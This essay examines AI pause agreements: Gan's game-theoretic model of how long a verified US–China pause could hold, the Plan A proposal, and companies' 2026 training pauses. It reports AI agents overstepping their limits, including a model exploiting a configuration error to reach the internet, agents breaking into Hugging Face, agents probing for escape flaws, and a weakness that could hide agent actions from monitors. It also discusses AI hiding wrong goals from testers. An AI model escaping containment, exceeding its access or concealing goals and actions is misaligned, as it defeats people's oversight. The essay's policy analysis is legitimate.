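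Some politicians support a permanent restriction. In November 2026 the US representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says a permanent pause might fail because the agreement would eventually collapse and because a longer pause would give a hidden project more time. Hardware also keeps getting cheaper. Dismantling the factories that make advanced chips would slow this, but a hidden stock of old chips would then give its owner a much larger advantage.

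Safe AI comes closest to a settled endpoint, but one safe system would not be enough if somebody else could still build an unsafe one. In Gan's simulation, after a two-year pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other, and 79 per cent if the other country's project continues. The endpoint therefore has to include a way for safe AI, or the governments that control it, to prevent unsafe projects elsewhere.

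### How long a verified pause could hold

Gan mainly asks how long two countries could keep a pause going if each suspects the other of cheating. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader, and both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it.

The leader has more than six months, because the follower was making much of its progress by learning from the leader, and a halted leader provides less and less to learn. Let u be the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own when the leader stops. In the simplest version of the model, a follower that had been keeping pace needs

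(1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u

times the original lead to catch up. If u is 3.9, about 80 per cent of its progress was copied and the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead gives 12 months to respond. Gan takes the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, and infers the copied share from them. Nobody has measured it.

The time to respond shrinks during the pause even though neither country's AI improves. Companies keep installing chips, and Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, this growth doubles research capacity only once a year. A secret project that starts later can therefore make the same progress in less time.

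Gan combines this with a game. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race, while one that cheats successfully gets 3.2. Inspectors make findings at a rate of m a month, so they catch a cheat within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country that they catch ends up in a race. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1 + e^(−mw) × 3.2,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The agreement can therefore hold only while the response time is at least 6.9 months.

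| Months into the pause | Time to respond, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | What complying is worth after that cost | Better than a race, worth 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last 31.8 months, almost all of the planned three-year pause. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither country would join. The date moves up to month 10.9 if two months pass between detecting a violation and restarting, or if computing power doubles every three months. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, extends the agreement to month 25.5 because complying becomes safer.

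Rivals with similar computing power have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so the agreement could never start at the baseline cost of monitoring.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and he does not claim to predict how long a real treaty would last. His agreement also deters cheating without reliably stopping it. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would catch cheating in time in only 32 per cent of cases. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would probably not be caught in time.

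In Gan's model, the agreement can fail because governments fear a race either too much or too little. Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the scenario he simulates, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the risk enough to make the threat credible, but monitoring becomes too expensive after month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 per cent risk of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

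### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, the most detailed proposal for reaching an endpoint. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A argues that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and continue to superintelligence in 2040.

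In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, says the two countries would take joint control of new chips, trace about 98.5 per cent of existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. They would raise a common ceiling on AI capability together. During the pause, AI systems in closely guarded data centres would work on making more powerful AI safe. Once people were confident that these systems were fully trustworthy, they would give the systems the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while governments, elected or not, continued to make policy. Nobody could then break the deal and start a dangerous project, so inspections would no longer be needed to prevent one.

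Plan A defines a settled endpoint, but reaching it carries a very large step risk of its own, because people might be unable to take power back from the AI if they had misjudged it. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, rejected this kind of endpoint in an essay published on 22 November 2026. VOA quotes him as saying that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI".

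Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, says in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the years in the plan are estimates and that the pause can continue if the safety problem remains unsolved. But the plan also treats too long a pause as dangerous. Alexander points out that arms control treaties tend to collapse, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, cites an estimate that the agreement has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years. If that rate stayed constant, a restriction would have about a 3 per cent chance of lasting 50 years intact.

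Gan intends his model as a test for Plan A, and a five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in his main example. The plan also addresses the growth of computing power. Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down after several years, the countries would race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. The plan would therefore put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, close to the rival. If the deal failed, each owner would destroy its own centres to stop the rival from capturing them. If that worked, neither side would have gained capacity during the pause, and Gan's clock would stop. But each government would have to believe in advance that the other would destroy some of its most valuable property.

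Plan A would also require companies to publish their research methods, which would make Gan's problem worse. Publication would help safety researchers and prevent any one company or country from dominating, but it would also let others catch up, and near equals have less time to answer a violation. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals lasts 12.4 months if a cheat needs a year's progress to gain a decisive lead, but it cannot start if six months' progress is enough.

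Kokotajlo's team thinks there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if they do. Governments have so far agreed on much less. VOA reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that a White House accord signed by six American technology companies in September calls for internal controls, safety teams, outside audits and board oversight, but it is not legally enforceable.

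### The developers' pauses of 2026

AI companies have meanwhile interrupted their own work. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei had called for an extra year or two, which does not specify what should be true when the time is up. In Gan's main example, rival countries could sustain one extra year but not two.

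OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October.

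OpenAI therefore repaired the containment and continued with the same kind of training. The company judged for itself when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several more weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

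On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which had a different cause. The company would postpone the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for part of the delay.

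Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January. This condition for resuming covers only one model, and Anthropic decides whether it has been met. The next model could raise the same problem at a higher level of capability. Both companies' pauses resemble repeated limited disruption in this respect, but a developer that pauses its own work has no adversary trying to rebuild and can use the time to fix what went wrong.

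Neither pause came with a final state. Amodei did propose federal laws that would require companies to assess risks before every training run and let a regulator block a model that was too dangerous. A few hours after his announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Because people could keep raising these limits, they would only control how fast AI becomes more capable, whereas a fixed limit would be a kind of permanent restriction.

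### Whether AI needs an endpoint

Like policing, regulation of dangerous technologies usually has no endpoint. Aviation regulators, for example, investigate each crash and tighten the rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies, argue for making society more resilient. They warn that measures to contain a superintelligence could concentrate power and so worsen AI's ordinary harms. On this view, OpenAI's pause was regulation working as it should, although the company imposed it on itself.

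Continuing regulation works for aircraft because crashes are visible and the world survives them. Kokotajlo doubts that AI will keep meeting those conditions. A capable system with the wrong goals might recognise that they are wrong and hide them until nobody could correct it, so testing would not reveal the most important failures. OpenAI noticed its model's escape in September, but the weakness that could have hidden hundreds of actions shows that monitoring can fail unnoticed. Whether continuing regulation is enough for AI depends mainly on how often people will notice failures and survive them.

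In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) made the best-known case against an indefinite pause. He thought a short pause might easily become permanent. Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after Fukushima in 2011 and ended up phasing it out. He argued that nobody could prove a new AI system was safe, and that restarting would look more frightening every year as computing power accumulated. He expected that enforcing a pause for decades would eventually require something close to a global police state, because training advanced AI would become cheap. Even if a ban made computing ten times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware might cancel the increase within a decade. Meanwhile, people would go without the medicines and wealth that AI could have provided.

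One moratorium on Barnett's own list weakens the argument about enforcement. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and the states that signed it have kept to it without a world government. But a small AI project would be much harder to detect from abroad than such a test. Barnett agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the arguments for one had little to do with how real AI systems behaved. That objection is weaker now that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, although none of those incidents was a catastrophe and they don't show that one is likely.

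Supporters of a slowdown partly agree with him, because they also think waiting has little value in itself. The *Five counterintuitive insights* essay argues that five years used well could reduce the danger far more than ten used badly. To use the time well, developers would need AI systems capable enough to help with safety research and similar enough to later systems for the results to carry over. Much of the safety work done before developers adopted the transformer, for example, would have been wasted. Developers would also have to accept slower or more expensive methods if they were safer, such as keeping a model's reasoning in words people can read.

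The essay puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 per cent after one that simply limits computing power, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are the personal guesses of someone who helped to write the plan. The essay also says that pausing too early or to no effect could leave the world worse off, because it would use up political support and the leader's advantage while chips accumulated.

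In Gan's simulation, a one-year pause by the leading country while its rival keeps racing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent if the leader uses the computers that were improving AI for safety work instead. If it uses them to serve customers, the chance falls only to 71 per cent. A country whose computers had been sabotaged would have far fewer available for either purpose.
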